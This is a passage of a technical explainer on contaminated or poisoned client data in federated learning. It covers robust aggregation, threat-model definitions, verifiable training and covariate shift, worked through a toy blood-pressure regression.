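# Contaminated client data in federated learning: threat models, bias and consistent estimation

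## Federated learning and how corrupted data enters it

Federated learning trains one statistical model on data that never leave the people or institutions holding them. Each participant, called a client, computes a correction to the model from its own records and sends only that correction, called an update. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were thinking of phones, which hold photographs and typed messages that are useful for training but often too private or too large to upload.

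Clients can also be organisations. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes training across devices, with up to ten billion clients, from training across organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them. Hospitals are one example. They may have many patients in total, but the records lie in separate health systems that cannot easily pool them (Boutros, 2026, *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*). Four US cancer centres are currently trying out a shared platform with eight pilot projects (Fred Hutch, 2026). One project aims to predict which patients with cancer in their bones would benefit from early radiation. Each centre trains the model on roughly 70% of its own de-identified data, a central location merges the results, and the updated model goes back to the centres, which test it on the remaining 30%.

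Federated learning keeps each client's data private, so only the client can check it. McMahan and colleagues listed corrupted updates from clients among the practical problems of a deployed system, but left them outside the scope of their paper.

### One round of training

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. A loss function measures how badly the formula predicts one observation, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change of θ would raise the loss fastest. Training moves θ the opposite way. In the simplest federated algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues call FedSGD, a round with all clients taking part goes as follows:

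1. The server sends the current θ to every client.
2. Each client computes the gradient of the loss on each of its own observations, averages these gradients, and sends the average back.
3. The server averages what it receives and replaces θ by θ − η × (average gradient), where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number.

The server weights clients by how many observations they hold. If M clients hold n observations each, the weights are equal and the server takes a plain mean of their gradients. That mean equals the gradient on all N = Mn observations, so the round is equivalent to one gradient step on the pooled data. Corrupted records therefore affect the model as they would in a central database, but no one at the centre can inspect them.

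Practical systems modify the basic procedure. In Federated Averaging, also from McMahan and colleagues, each client takes several gradient steps before sending its parameters to the server, which averages them. When the clients are phones, the server samples between 50 and 5,000 devices each round, as Avent and colleagues estimate, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds.

Some systems have no server, either because nobody suitable can run one or because it would be a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Clients instead exchange parameters with their neighbours in a network. *Adaptive Decentralized Federated Learning for Robust Optimization* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which each client averages the parameters it receives from its neighbours, then takes one gradient step from that average using its own data. The system has M local models rather than a single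 current one, and if it is well designed, these gradually come to agree. Wu and colleagues call this decentralised federated learning, but Avent and colleagues reserve the word "federated" for training with a server and call training without one fully decentralised, or peer-to-peer, learning.

### The statistical terms, in one regression

Suppose a hospital wants to know how the dose of a drug, x, affects the fall in a patient's blood pressure, y. Measure both from their averages, scale x so that the average of x² is 1, and suppose that

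y = θ_0 x + ε, with θ_0 = 2,

where ε is random noise, independent of the dose, with mean 0 and variance 1. The hospital does not know the 2 and has to estimate it.

For a guess θ, the loss on one patient is ½(y − θx)², half the squared error of the prediction θx. Its gradient with respect to θ is x(θx − y). For a patient with x = 1 and y = 2.3, the gradient at θ = 0 is −2.3, so subtracting it raises θ and moves the prediction toward 2.3.

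The expected loss is the average loss over the whole population from which the hospital's patients come. Here it is ½(θ − 2)² + ½. The population minimiser, the value of θ that makes this loss smallest, is 2, and the remaining ½ is noise that no choice of θ can remove. The hospital has only n patients on file, so it minimises the average loss on those patients. The solution, the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², will differ slightly from 2.

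If the study were repeated many times with new patients, the estimator's bias would be the average of its results minus the target. Its variance would be the average squared distance of the results from their average, and its standard error is the square root of the variance. In this regression the standard error is close to 1/√n, which is about 0.1 for a hospital with 100 patients and about 0.03 for ten such hospitals pooled. A consistent estimator converges to the target as the amount of data grows. A small standard error is not evidence of consistency, because an estimator can also converge to a wrong value.

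### Mean, median and trimmed mean

One bad client affects everyone through the server's averaging step, and most defences change that step. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, replace the mean with one of two other aggregation rules and leave the rest of the training round unchanged. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of the clients' updates for each parameter. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean instead discards a fixed fraction β, below one half, of those values from each end and averages the rest.

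Take five numbers that should all be near 2, one of them wrong: 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4 and −2.0.

| Rule | What it does | Result | Result if −2.0 were −2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | adds all five, divides by 5 | 1.24 | −398.36 |
| Median | takes the third in order | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.2 | drops the lowest and the highest, averages three | 1.93 | 1.93 |

The four good numbers average 2.05. Neither robust rule recovers that average exactly, because a wrong value at the bottom of the list shifts the median down by half a position, and trimming discards the good value 2.4. Making the wrong number more extreme does not increase either error, whereas a single client can shift the mean by any amount.

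When there is more than one parameter, the coordinate-wise median can be a vector that no client sent. For example, the coordinate-wise median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0).

### Ten hospitals, one with the wrong sign

Suppose ten hospitals, with 100 patients each, fit the blood-pressure regression together. Nine record y as pressure before treatment minus pressure after. The tenth subtracts in the opposite order, so it records −y instead of y, and every fall in pressure appears as a rise. In the notation used from here on, the number of clients M is 10, the number of contaminated clients f is 1, and the contamination fraction ϱ = f/M is 0.1. Wu and colleagues simulate the same corruption, which they call bit-flipping, with 100 clients of 100 observations each.

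The tenth hospital runs the software correctly. It receives the same θ as the others, applies the same gradient formula to every record and reports the true average. If the subtraction happened before the data reached the training program, an audit of the program's code would find no error. But the patient with x = 1 and a real fall of 2.3 now appears as y = −2.3, and at θ = 0 contributes a gradient of +2.3 instead of −2.3. At θ = 1 the hospital computes +3.3 instead of −1.3, so the error can change the size of the gradient as well as its sign.

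On average a clean hospital sends θ − 2 and the tenth sends θ + 2. Starting from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, and ignoring sampling noise, training with the mean runs like this:

| Round | θ at the start | Each clean hospital sends | The tenth sends | Mean | New θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2.0 | +2.0 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −1.2 | +2.8 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.8 | +3.2 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
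| Limit | 1.6 | −0.4 | +3.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

Training stops at 1.6, where nine small upward pulls balance one large downward pull. More patients per hospital would shrink the standard error but would not move the estimate from 1.6 towards 2, so the estimator is not consistent. There are also too few other clients to dilute the error. Wu and colleagues make this point about hospitals, which may each hold plenty of data but are usually quite limited in number.

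The tenth hospital could not detect the corruption by fitting the regression to its own records, because its expected loss, ½(θ + 2)² + ½, has a minimum at −2 that is exactly as low as the other hospitals' minimum at 2. Testing the shared model would be more revealing, since at θ = 1.6 the expected loss is about 0.6 at a clean hospital and about 7 at the tenth. A validation stage like the one at the cancer centres would probably reveal this difference but not its cause, because a hospital whose patients really did respond differently to the drug could see the same result.

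Without a server, the error spreads unevenly. Suppose the ten hospitals form a circle and each receives parameters from the next two, an arrangement that Wu and colleagues also simulate, though with more neighbours. After one step from θ = 0, the clean hospitals are at 1 and the tenth is at −1. Hospitals 8 and 9 each receive one 1 and one −1, average them to 0, and lose all the progress of the first round. The other seven clean hospitals receive only good values. Although only a tenth of the clients are contaminated, half the parameters that hospitals 8 and 9 receive are wrong. Switching to the median would not help them, since the median of two numbers is their mean.

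### Other ways for data to go wrong

Sign reversals happen in medical research. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Retraction*, withdrew a study of a gene variant and liver cancer because they had accidentally switched the experimental and control groups and reported the opposite result. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial in which a self-management plan for chronic lung disease seemed to keep patients out of hospital. The investigators then corrected a programming error and found that patients on the plan had had 1.4 admissions and emergency visits for the disease in six months, against 0.7 under usual care. Either error could occur inside one client, although neither case involved federated learning. If the two groups are coded +1 and −1, swapping them reverses the sign of x instead of y, and the gradient formula then gives the same numbers that the tenth hospital sends.

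Such slips are one of many kinds of data error. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis*, a review of 884 retraction notices, found problems with generating or acquiring data in 42% of them, including faulty measurements, misidentified subjects and positive results entered as negative. Retracted papers are not a representative sample, so this figure does not estimate the error rate in ordinary hospital records. In federated systems, Avent and colleagues point to bugs in the code that prepares data on the client. Such a bug might invert an image's pixels, and the server cannot detect it directly. They also mention poor cameras and users who accidentally mark a recommendation as irrelevant.

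In the blood-pressure regression, some of these faults bias the slope and others do not. A gauge that adds random error to y, unrelated to the dose, leaves the population minimiser at 2 and only makes the estimate noisier. A constant error in y doesn't affect the slope either, because x averages zero. Random error in the recorded dose lowers the minimiser to 1 if the error has the same variance as the dose itself. Mislabelling that reverses the sign of y for a random quarter of patients also lowers it to 1, since (1 − 2 × ¼) × 2 = 1. The faults that move the minimiser matter most here, because collecting more data does not average them away.

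Someone may also falsify the data on purpose, which the security literature calls data poisoning. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists random noise, random relabelling and targeted relabelling, which is meant to make the finished model commit one particular mistake. Papers define the term differently. That survey also applies it to clients that alter the parameters they send, while *GShield* (2025) limits it to attacks on the training data and calls tampering with updates model poisoning. The attack in *PCDM* (2026) is data poisoning in the narrower sense. Before training starts, each malicious client uses a generator and its own records to produce a poisoned dataset, which replaces its real one. It then receives the model, trains and uploads in every round, as the tenth hospital does.

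## Specifying what a contaminated client can do

The tenth hospital and the malicious client in *PCDM* both run the training program exactly as instructed. This leaves open questions such as which datasets such a client may hold, how many clients hold them, and whether anyone chose the datasets with the other clients in mind. Papers on contaminated data answer these questions differently, and a guarantee under one set of answers may not hold under another.

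### Four definitions

Wu and colleagues define a client as contaminated if its population minimiser, θ_m, differs from θ_0. All M clients follow the protocol, and a fixed set of fewer than half of them is contaminated. As n grows, the estimate that a client would compute from its own records converges to its θ_m, with an error of order 1/√n.

In *Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025), the adversary knows the data distribution of every clean client. Before training, it chooses a distribution q_m for each contaminated client m, which then draws its n records from q_m.

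*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the narrowest definition of a contaminated client. The client's features are true, but any share of its labels (the recorded outcomes in a classification task) may be wrong.

Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, let chance decide which clients are contaminated. Their clients jointly estimate a mean, and each randomises what it sends in order to protect individual records. If D_m is client m's whole dataset, the model is

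D_m ~ (1 − ε) Pⁿ + ε G_m.

Client m is clean with probability 1 − ε, in which case it holds n independent draws from a distribution P that all clean clients share. With probability ε, independently of the other clients, its dataset comes from G_m, which can be any distribution over whole datasets. Here ε is a probability below one half, not the noise in the blood-pressure regression. The records in a contaminated dataset need not be independent of each other, so the dataset could be one invented patient's record repeated n times.

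| Definition | A clean client | A contaminated or Byzantine client | Which clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | shares the conditional distribution of y given x, so θ_m = θ_0 | has any data with θ_m ≠ θ_0 | a fixed set, ϱ < ½ |
| Boudou and colleagues, data poisoning | draws records from its own distribution p_m | draws records from a chosen q_m | f < M/2 |
| Peng and colleagues | has true features and labels | has true features, any share of labels wrong | a fixed set; ϱ < ½ for robust rules, ϱ < 1 for the mean |
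| Ng and colleagues | draws records from a common P | draws its whole dataset from an arbitrary G_m | each client with probability ε < ½ |
| Boudou and colleagues, Byzantine | draws records from its own distribution p_m | needs no data and may send any vector | f < M/2 |

The same fault can count as contamination under one definition and not under another. A gauge that adds random error to y leaves the hospital's minimiser at 2, so Wu and colleagues would call the hospital clean. The hospital is contaminated under the definition of Ng and colleagues, because its records no longer come from P.

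Wu and colleagues' definition of a contaminated client also covers clients with no faulty records. In one of their simulations, the outcomes on contaminated clients follow a different true parameter vector, in which 5 of the 50 coefficients equal 1 instead of 10. A hospital whose patients really responded differently to the drug would therefore count as contaminated.

Their theory also requires contaminated clients to be distinguishable, meaning that the expected gradient of each one at θ_0 must exceed some fixed size. A gauge that reads 1% high moves the hospital's minimiser from 2 to 2.02, which formally meets the condition. But with 100 patients the standard error is 0.1, five times the shift, and the hospital would need about 10,000 patients to reduce the standard error to half the shift.

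### Contaminated records and contaminated clients

Ng and colleagues adapt Peter Huber's 1964 model, in which contamination affects individual records. Each observation comes from (1 − ε)P + εG, where G can be any distribution. For a given ε, the original and adapted models produce the same expected amount of bad data but distribute it differently.

Suppose ten hospitals have 100 patients each, ε = 0.1, and the corruption reverses the sign of y. Under Huber's model, about 10 records are wrong in every hospital, and each hospital's minimiser is (1 − 2 × 0.1) × 2 = 1.6. The ten estimates are all near 1.6, so their median is too, and comparing hospitals would not reveal a problem. Under batch contamination, on average one of the ten hospitals is corrupted. If exactly one is, the mean of the estimates is again about 1.6, but the median stays close to 2. Robust aggregation across clients can therefore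 help only when the bad data are in a minority of clients.

With ten hospitals and ε = 0.1, one hospital is contaminated on average, but there is a 35% chance that none is and roughly a 0.2% chance that at least five are, enough to make the median fail. The second figure assumes that hospitals are contaminated independently. If five hospitals export their records through the same software, one bug can reverse the sign in all five.

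According to Ng and colleagues, Qiao and Valiant began the work on contaminated batches in 2017 by studying how to learn a discrete distribution when an adversary may control a fraction of the batches. The idea of a Byzantine client arose separately in computer science. Lamport, Shostak and Pease described Byzantine failures in 1982 for distributed computer systems in general, and in 2017 Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, an aggregation rule for distributed learning that selects an update by its distance from the others.

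Wu and colleagues cite *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) for the contaminated-data adversary. In that paper, an attacker inserts invented records into one central dataset for linear regression. There are no clients and no training protocol between them, but both adversaries act only through the data.

### Which updates a dataset can produce

For a model with d parameters, an update is a list of d numbers, and a Byzantine client can send any such list. A contaminated client can only send what its data yield. If ∇ℓ(x, y; θ) is the gradient of the loss on one record, the set of updates open to it at θ is

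R(θ) = { (1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(x_i, y_i; θ) : (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n) is an allowed dataset }.

The size of this reachable set depends on the model and on the values that the data may take.

In linear regression with several features, the gradient on one record is x(xᵀθ − y), where xᵀθ is the prediction. An attacker who wants the client to send a vector g can set x = g and y = gᵀθ − 1. The prediction then exceeds the outcome by 1, so the gradient is g, and n copies of the record also average to g. So if features and outcomes can take any value, R(θ) contains every vector, and in a single round the contaminated client can send any vector that a Byzantine client can.

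Allowing the attacker to change only the outcomes may not shrink the set of vectors the client can reach. With the features fixed, the client can reach every weighted sum of its feature vectors. If d of its records have linearly independent features, these sums include every d-dimensional vector. In the simulations of Wu and colleagues, each client has 100 records and 50 features, so false outcomes would be enough to reach any vector.

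Limits on the recorded values shrink the reachable set. Jagielski and colleagues scale features and outcomes to lie between 0 and 1 and hold the attacker to that range. Suppose the data-entry form in the blood-pressure regression rejects scaled doses beyond ±2 and changes in pressure beyond ±10. No record can then contribute a gradient larger than 2 × (2|θ| + 10), which is 20 at θ = 0 and 28 at θ = 2. The reachable set is therefore bounded at each θ, although the bound grows with |θ|.

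Softmax regression, a standard method for sorting records into K classes, has a bound that does not depend on θ. The model has a block of parameters θ_k for each class and gives class k the probability

p_k = exp(θ_kᵀx) / Σ_j exp(θ_jᵀx).

The loss is −log p_y, where y is the recorded class. Its gradient with respect to θ_k is (p_k − 1[y = k]) x, where 1[y = k] equals 1 if k is the recorded class and 0 otherwise. The factor p_k − 1[y = k] lies between −1 and 1 for any label and any θ. Peng and colleagues deduce that the whole gradient is never longer than 2‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the feature vector. An image of 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1 has length at most 28, so no label can produce a gradient longer than 56. An attacker who can also replace the images cannot exceed this bound unless the program accepts larger pixel values.

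Contaminated data cannot produce some vectors, even with unlimited features. The bracketed terms sum to zero over the K classes, so the K blocks of every softmax gradient sum to the zero vector. A Byzantine client can send a vector whose blocks don't sum to zero, but this alone would do little harm, because adding the same vector to every block leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

For neural networks, Peng and colleagues provide measurements rather than a proof. They trained a two-layer network on handwritten digits and a convolutional network on small colour photographs, with one client in ten holding false labels. In both cases, the distance between that client's gradient and the average clean gradient remained bounded during training.

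Boudou and colleagues assume in their theorems that no record, corrupted or clean, has a gradient longer than some constant C. Least-squares regression with unbounded outcomes violates this assumption, so their results on data poisoning cover the blood-pressure example only if the recorded values and θ are bounded.

### Corruption fixed before training or renewed each round

Being able to send any vector in one round is weaker than being able to do so in every round. Suppose an attacker controls the tenth hospital's records and enters x = 1 and y = −38 for all its patients. At θ = 0 the hospital sends +38, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the shared model moves from 0 to −1. If the attacker can't touch the records again, training settles at −2. If the attacker can rewrite them every round, it never settles:

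| Round | New θ, y = −38 throughout | Rewritten y | New θ, y rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −38 | −1 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −58 | −2.5 |
| 3 | −1.75 | −88 | −4.75 |
| Limit | −2 | | none |

With x = 1, a fixed dataset always pulls θ toward the same point, the average of its y. Each time the attacker rewrites the records, that point moves further away. Fixed data can also make training diverge, but only if the attacker enters very large doses, which steepen the loss until the learning rate is too high.

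Boudou and colleagues allow only corruption that precedes training. Peng and colleagues used digit images to test corruption both before and during training. Their static attack permanently relabels the digit b as 9 − b, and their dynamic attack gives each image the label to which the current model assigns the lowest probability. The dynamic attacker needs access to the records while training runs, which is easy for someone who owns the phone that holds them but harder for someone who once inserted false entries into a hospital database.

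### Record counts, motives and coordination

All four definitions take the number of records on each client as given. The attacker in Jagielski and colleagues adds records instead of altering existing ones, which can increase a client's influence in federated learning because FedSGD weights clients by how much data they hold. If one of ten hospitals adds 900 invented patients to its 100 real ones, it has 1,000 of the 1,900 records in the federation and 53% of the weight, though ϱ is still 0.1. The threat model should therefore specify whether a client can inflate its record count, as well as how many clients are contaminated, or the server should cap the weights.

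None of the definitions depends on motive, because a sign error has the same effect on training whether it is accidental or deliberate. Intent matters for how bad a case to plan for, since an attacker can search for the most damaging records. Jagielski and colleagues write this search as two nested problems: the attacker chooses the false records that maximise the error on clean data, given that the victim will fit the model to the true and false records together. In their case study on the blood thinner warfarin, such records changed the recommended dose for 75% of patients, by 93% on average. Accidental errors are not chosen to maximise damage, so these figures describe a worst case for accidental contamination rather than its expected effect.

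Coordination among contaminated clients can matter as much as their number. Suppose eight of the ten hospitals have their minimiser at 2, one has it at −2, and one has it at 6 because it recorded three times the true change in pressure. The mean of the minimisers is still 2. If both faulty hospitals have their minimiser at −2, the mean falls to 1.2. The adversary in Boudou and colleagues chooses every q_m and can bias them all in the same direction. Wu and colleagues assume that observations on different clients are independent, which excludes clients that copy each other's invented records but still allows several to err in the same direction.

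Papers also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish a white-box attacker, who knows the training data and even the fitted parameters, from a black-box attacker, who knows the features and the algorithm but has to collect substitute data. A federated client falls between the two, because it receives the current parameters in every round but never sees other clients' records. Boudou and colleagues assume that their data poisoner knows the clean clients' distributions and that their Byzantine client sees everything sent between the clean clients and the server. These two adversaries differ in what they know as well as in what they can send, so a comparison between them reflects both differences.

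### Weaker attacks that more clients can suffer

A Byzantine client can always train properly on a corrupted dataset and send the result. Every data attack is therefore also an update attack, so f Byzantine clients can do any damage that f contaminated clients can, and a guarantee against any f Byzantine clients also holds against f contaminated ones. The reverse does not hold in general. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) calls attacks on updates strictly stronger than attacks on data. The regression example suggests that this needs qualifying, because the two coincide for a single round with unlimited data, and Farhadkhani and colleagues proved a form of equivalence in 2022.

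These comparisons assume the same f for both adversaries, which is often unrealistic. An attacker has to control the client's software to alter an update. Mozaffari and colleagues describe taking over genuine devices as costly, since the attacker has to get past anti-malware software. Fake clients are much cheaper where the system admits them, because one machine can emulate many phones.

Corrupting data can require far less access than altering the training program. Peng and colleagues give the example of a well-secured email system in a large organisation, where a hostile user can't alter the program but can mark spam as legitimate mail. Jagielski and colleagues mention that attackers can submit entries to platforms such as VirusTotal, which collect signs of malicious software that later serve as training data. Data can also be corrupted by accident, without an attacker. A rule that tolerates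 one Byzantine hospital in ten no longer guarantees protection if four of the ten share a faulty export program.

### What a proof of correct training rules out

Cryptography can remove a Byzantine client's extra freedom. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026) describes the two tools this requires. A commitment is a code the client publishes that hides a value and prevents the client from changing it later. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone else that a statement about the hidden value is true without revealing anything more. A client can produce a valid proof if and only if its statement is true.

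To prove correct training, a client commits to its dataset before the first round. In each round it then proves that its update is the average gradient of the committed records at the current θ. A Byzantine client could otherwise send any vector, but this proof restricts it to one. It can't enlarge a gradient, reuse an old one or rewrite its records between rounds. Boudou and colleagues add that proofs can verify that the records lie in an appropriate range. This helps substantially in linear regression, because without a range limit a committed dataset can still contain a fall in pressure of 10,000.

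The tenth hospital passes all these checks. It commits to y = −2.3 for a patient whose pressure fell by 2.3. The value is plausible, because some patients' pressure rises, and the hospital computes the gradient correctly. The proof establishes only that the update was computed from the committed record, so it cannot detect that the record is wrong about the patient. Boudou and colleagues therefore recommend combining such proofs with learning algorithms that tolerate corrupted data.

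Whether a check can catch corrupted data depends on when the client corrupted it. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) verifies training without zero-knowledge proofs. A committee replays randomly chosen training steps on the committed data, using secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute on data that none of them can read. In its experiments the check rejected every attack, including label flipping, but *OPFL* states that the system does not prevent data poisoning. These findings are consistent because a replay exposes labels that a client flips after committing to its data but accepts labels that were already wrong.

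Those experiments assume an audit of every step, which is slow. With five clients, a small image network and audits of 1% of steps, Su and colleagues' process ran about 99 times faster than replaying every step and 626 times faster than a system based on zero-knowledge proofs. At that audit rate, if the audits are independent, a client that cheats in one step has a 1% chance of being caught, and one that cheats in 100 steps has a 63% chance. Clients also lose a deposit when they fail an audit, which is meant to deter cheating.

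A system described as verifiable may not check the clients' training. The proofs of Lesaignoux and colleagues show only that the server filtered and averaged the updates correctly. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), a client proves how closely its model's direction matches that of a benchmark model trained on clean data, and the server excludes clients with low scores. This could expose the tenth hospital, whose first update points in exactly the opposite direction to a clean one. Detecting the error would depend on the clean benchmark data, because the proof only prevents the hospital from misreporting its score.

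## Defining the parameter that the clean clients share

The blood-pressure regression example assumes that all nine clean hospitals have their population minimiser at 2, so training should recover 2. Real hospitals treat different patients at different doses, but a defence that compares clients with one another can find bad data only if the clean clients have something in common. Clean clients share one target parameter if the outcome depends on the features in the same way on each of them and the model can represent that dependence.

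### Different patients, same response

A client's data distribution consists of P(x), the distribution of features, and P(y|x), the distribution of outcomes given those features. Wu and colleagues let P(x) differ between clean clients but require P(y|x) to be the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, because features are also known as covariates. For example, one hospital can prescribe higher doses than another, as long as patients on the same dose have the same distribution of outcomes at both.

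A model is correctly specified if some value of its parameters reproduces the true relationship. For linear regression with squared error, it is enough that the mean outcome at each x equals xᵀθ_0. The expected gradient on client m at θ_0 is then

E_m[x(xᵀθ_0 − y)] = E_m[x(xᵀθ_0 − E[y|x])] = 0.

The first step averages over the outcomes at each fixed x, which makes the bracketed term zero at every x. The gradient is therefore zero regardless of how often a client encounters each value of x. Since squared error is convex, a zero gradient marks a minimum, so θ_m = θ_0 on every clean client.

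The clients can still send very different updates before θ reaches the shared value. If the average of x² is 0.25 at a low-dose hospital and 4 at a high-dose one, their expected gradients are 0.25(θ − 2) and 4(θ − 2). At θ = 0 these are −0.5 and −8, and the gradients are equal only at θ = 2.

The same result holds for logistic regression and other models fitted by maximum likelihood. Their loss is −log p_θ(y|x), where p_θ(y|x) is the probability or density that the model gives to outcome y at x. Feng and Tian (2024) give a short proof in *Lecture 3*. At any fixed x, the expected loss at θ minus the expected loss at θ_0 equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of y and the model's. This measure of discrepancy is never negative, and neither is its average over any distribution of x, so θ_0 minimises the expected loss on every clean client. Feng and Tian credit the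 original analysis to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000).

Feng and Tian also require the loss to curve upwards around θ_0. Suppose a hospital gives every patient the same dose and the model has an intercept and a slope. Many lines fit that hospital's data equally well, because they all pass through the one point it can observe. The true line is among them and the expected gradient there is zero, so the hospital does not bias training, but its data alone cannot determine the slope.

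Under squared error, clients can share a parameter without sharing P(y|x). Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations II*, call a regression target well-specified if it does not depend on the distribution of x, and note that for least-squares slopes it is enough for the mean of y to be linear in x. The noise need not be normal or have constant variance, which is why a noisy gauge leaves a hospital's minimiser at 2. The loss function also matters, because absolute error targets the median outcome instead of the mean, and the median and mean have different slopes if the noise becomes more skewed as the dose rises.

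Careless preprocessing can make the relationship differ between hospitals even when every record is correct. The regression scales the dose x so that the average of x² is 1. Each hospital might do this using only its own patients instead of dividing by a common number. One unit of scaled dose would then be 1.5 times as large at a hospital whose doses vary 1.5 times as much as elsewhere, so its minimiser would be 3 instead of 2.

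Feature corruption can also resemble covariate shift, but the two differ in whether the outcomes were generated from the features that the client recorded. In one scenario, Wu and colleagues draw each client's features from a different normal distribution and then generate the outcomes from those features using the common θ_0, so the clean minimisers are equal. In another, they replace the features on contaminated clients with 0.7x + v, where v is uniform on (0, 1), but keep the old outcomes. If the doses average zero, the same corruption in the blood-pressure regression would lower the minimiser from 2 to (0.7 × 2)/(0.49 + ⅓), or about 1.7.

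### When the model is wrong

Clients that share P(y|x) may still have different minimisers if the model is misspecified. For example, suppose that y = x² exactly on every client and that each client fits a straight line with an intercept. Suppose also that x is uniform on (0, 1) on one client and on (1, 2) on another.

The best slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. When x is uniform on an interval with midpoint c, the best slope is 2c, which is the steepness of the curve at the midpoint.

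| Data | Best line |
|---|---|
| x uniform on (0, 1) | y = x − 1/6 |
| x uniform on (1, 2) | y = 3x − 13/6 |
| both clients pooled | y = 2x − 2/3 |

Both clients are clean and have the same P(y|x), but their best slopes are 1 and 3. At the pooled line, the expected gradient for the slope is +1/12 on the first client and −1/12 on the second, so training stops because the two cancel, although neither is zero. If the model also has x² as a feature, the best coefficients are the same on both clients, with 1 for x² and 0 for the other two.

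Suppose eight clients in a federation have inputs in (0, 1) and two have inputs in (1, 2). A defence based on outlier detection could exclude the two, even though their data contain no errors. A line fitted to the other eight clients' data predicts 1.33 at x = 1.5, where the true value is 2.25.

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, gave the general theory of how an estimator behaves when the model is misspecified. It still converges to a well-defined limit, but the limit may not be the parameter of interest. With several clients, the limit also depends on which clients take part. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, describe how this can mislead people who compare studies. In their hypothetical example, trials in two places test a subsidy for higher education. Income depends on education through the same curve in both places,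 but average education differs, so the trials start from different parts of the curve and seem to find different effects. They add that such misspecification may be easy to diagnose with one feature but becomes much harder as the number of features grows.

*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) defines a model as correctly specified if it is correct at the feature values that occur in the populations being compared. A straight line may therefore be correct for ten hospitals that prescribe moderate doses, but become incorrect when an eleventh joins whose doses are so high that the response levels off.

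Omitting a feature can have a similar effect. Suppose the fall in blood pressure is 2x + z + ε, where x is the dose and z is the severity of the illness, with the same variance as x, and the model contains only x. If doctors at one hospital ignore severity when they choose the dose, that hospital's minimiser is 2. If doctors at another give sicker patients higher doses, so that x and z have a correlation of 0.5, that hospital's minimiser is 2.5. The drug has the same effect at both hospitals, but P(y|x) differs because dose predicts severity only at the second.

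Shimodaira's remedy for misspecification under covariate shift is to choose one population of interest and weight each record by the density of its x in that population divided by its density in the client's own data. All clients would then estimate the best line for the same population. The weights cannot help where a client has no data. In the y = x² example, no weighting of the first client's records can represent x between 1 and 2. The general understanding of how covariate shift and misspecification interact is still fairly immature, according to *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

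Where the clients' features overlap, refitting each client's model on the shared range can help to tell curvature from corruption. If x is uniform on (0, 1) at one client and on (0.5, 1.5) at another, linear fits to y = x² have slopes 1 and 2. Refitting both on records with x between 0.5 and 1 gives a slope of 1.5 at each. A client that had reversed the sign of y would get −1.5.

### Data selected by label

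Classification experiments often create differences between clients by giving them data with different labels. Wu and colleagues split the images of each of ten labels into 25 subsets, using handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and give each of 50 clients five subsets with different labels. Selecting records by their label usually changes P(y|x), so the resulting differences are usually not covariate shift.

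Suppose client m keeps a record with label y with probability s(y). Bayes' rule gives

P_m(y|x) = s(y)P(y|x) / Σ_k s(k)P(k|x),

where the sum runs over all labels k. If 20% of people with a certain test result have a disease, and a specialist hospital sees all of those but only a quarter of the healthy ones, then the proportion among its patients is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 50%.

The exception is when the features determine the label. P(y|x) is then 1 for one label and 0 for the others, and s(y) cancels out. Clear images of digits come close to this, since a legible 7 is a 7 on any client that holds it. But an untidy digit that is a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4 becomes a 4 with probability 1 on a client that has no 9s.

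Even with perfectly legible digits, no finite θ is optimal for every clean client if some clients lack a digit. Softmax regression gives every class a positive probability at any finite θ, so a client without 9s always sends an update that makes 9 less likely for its images. Its expected gradient approaches zero only as the model becomes certain of every label.

Selection causes fewer problems in logistic regression with two classes. In the disease example, it multiplies the odds of disease by 4 at every x. If the model is correctly specified, this adds log 4 to the specialist hospital's intercept, and the hospital still shares all its slopes with the other hospitals.

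### The conditions behind the theory

Wu and colleagues do not list correct specification among their numbered conditions. They assume its consequence directly, that θ_m = θ_0 on every clean client. This holds in their linear simulations, where a linear model generates the clean data. Their other conditions make the target well defined and possible to estimate. Condition 5 concerns the communication network, and the other five are as follows:

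| Condition | What it requires | What it is for | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parameter space | The search stays in a closed, bounded, convex set, with θ_0 and the contaminated clients' minimisers strictly inside | A minimum exists, and the gradient there is zero | A search limited to θ ≤ 1.5 stops at 1.5, where a clean hospital's expected gradient is −0.5 |
| 2. Independence | All records are independent, and those on one client have the same distribution | Averages over records approach their expected values | A hospital files every patient four times, so 100 records hold the information of 25 |
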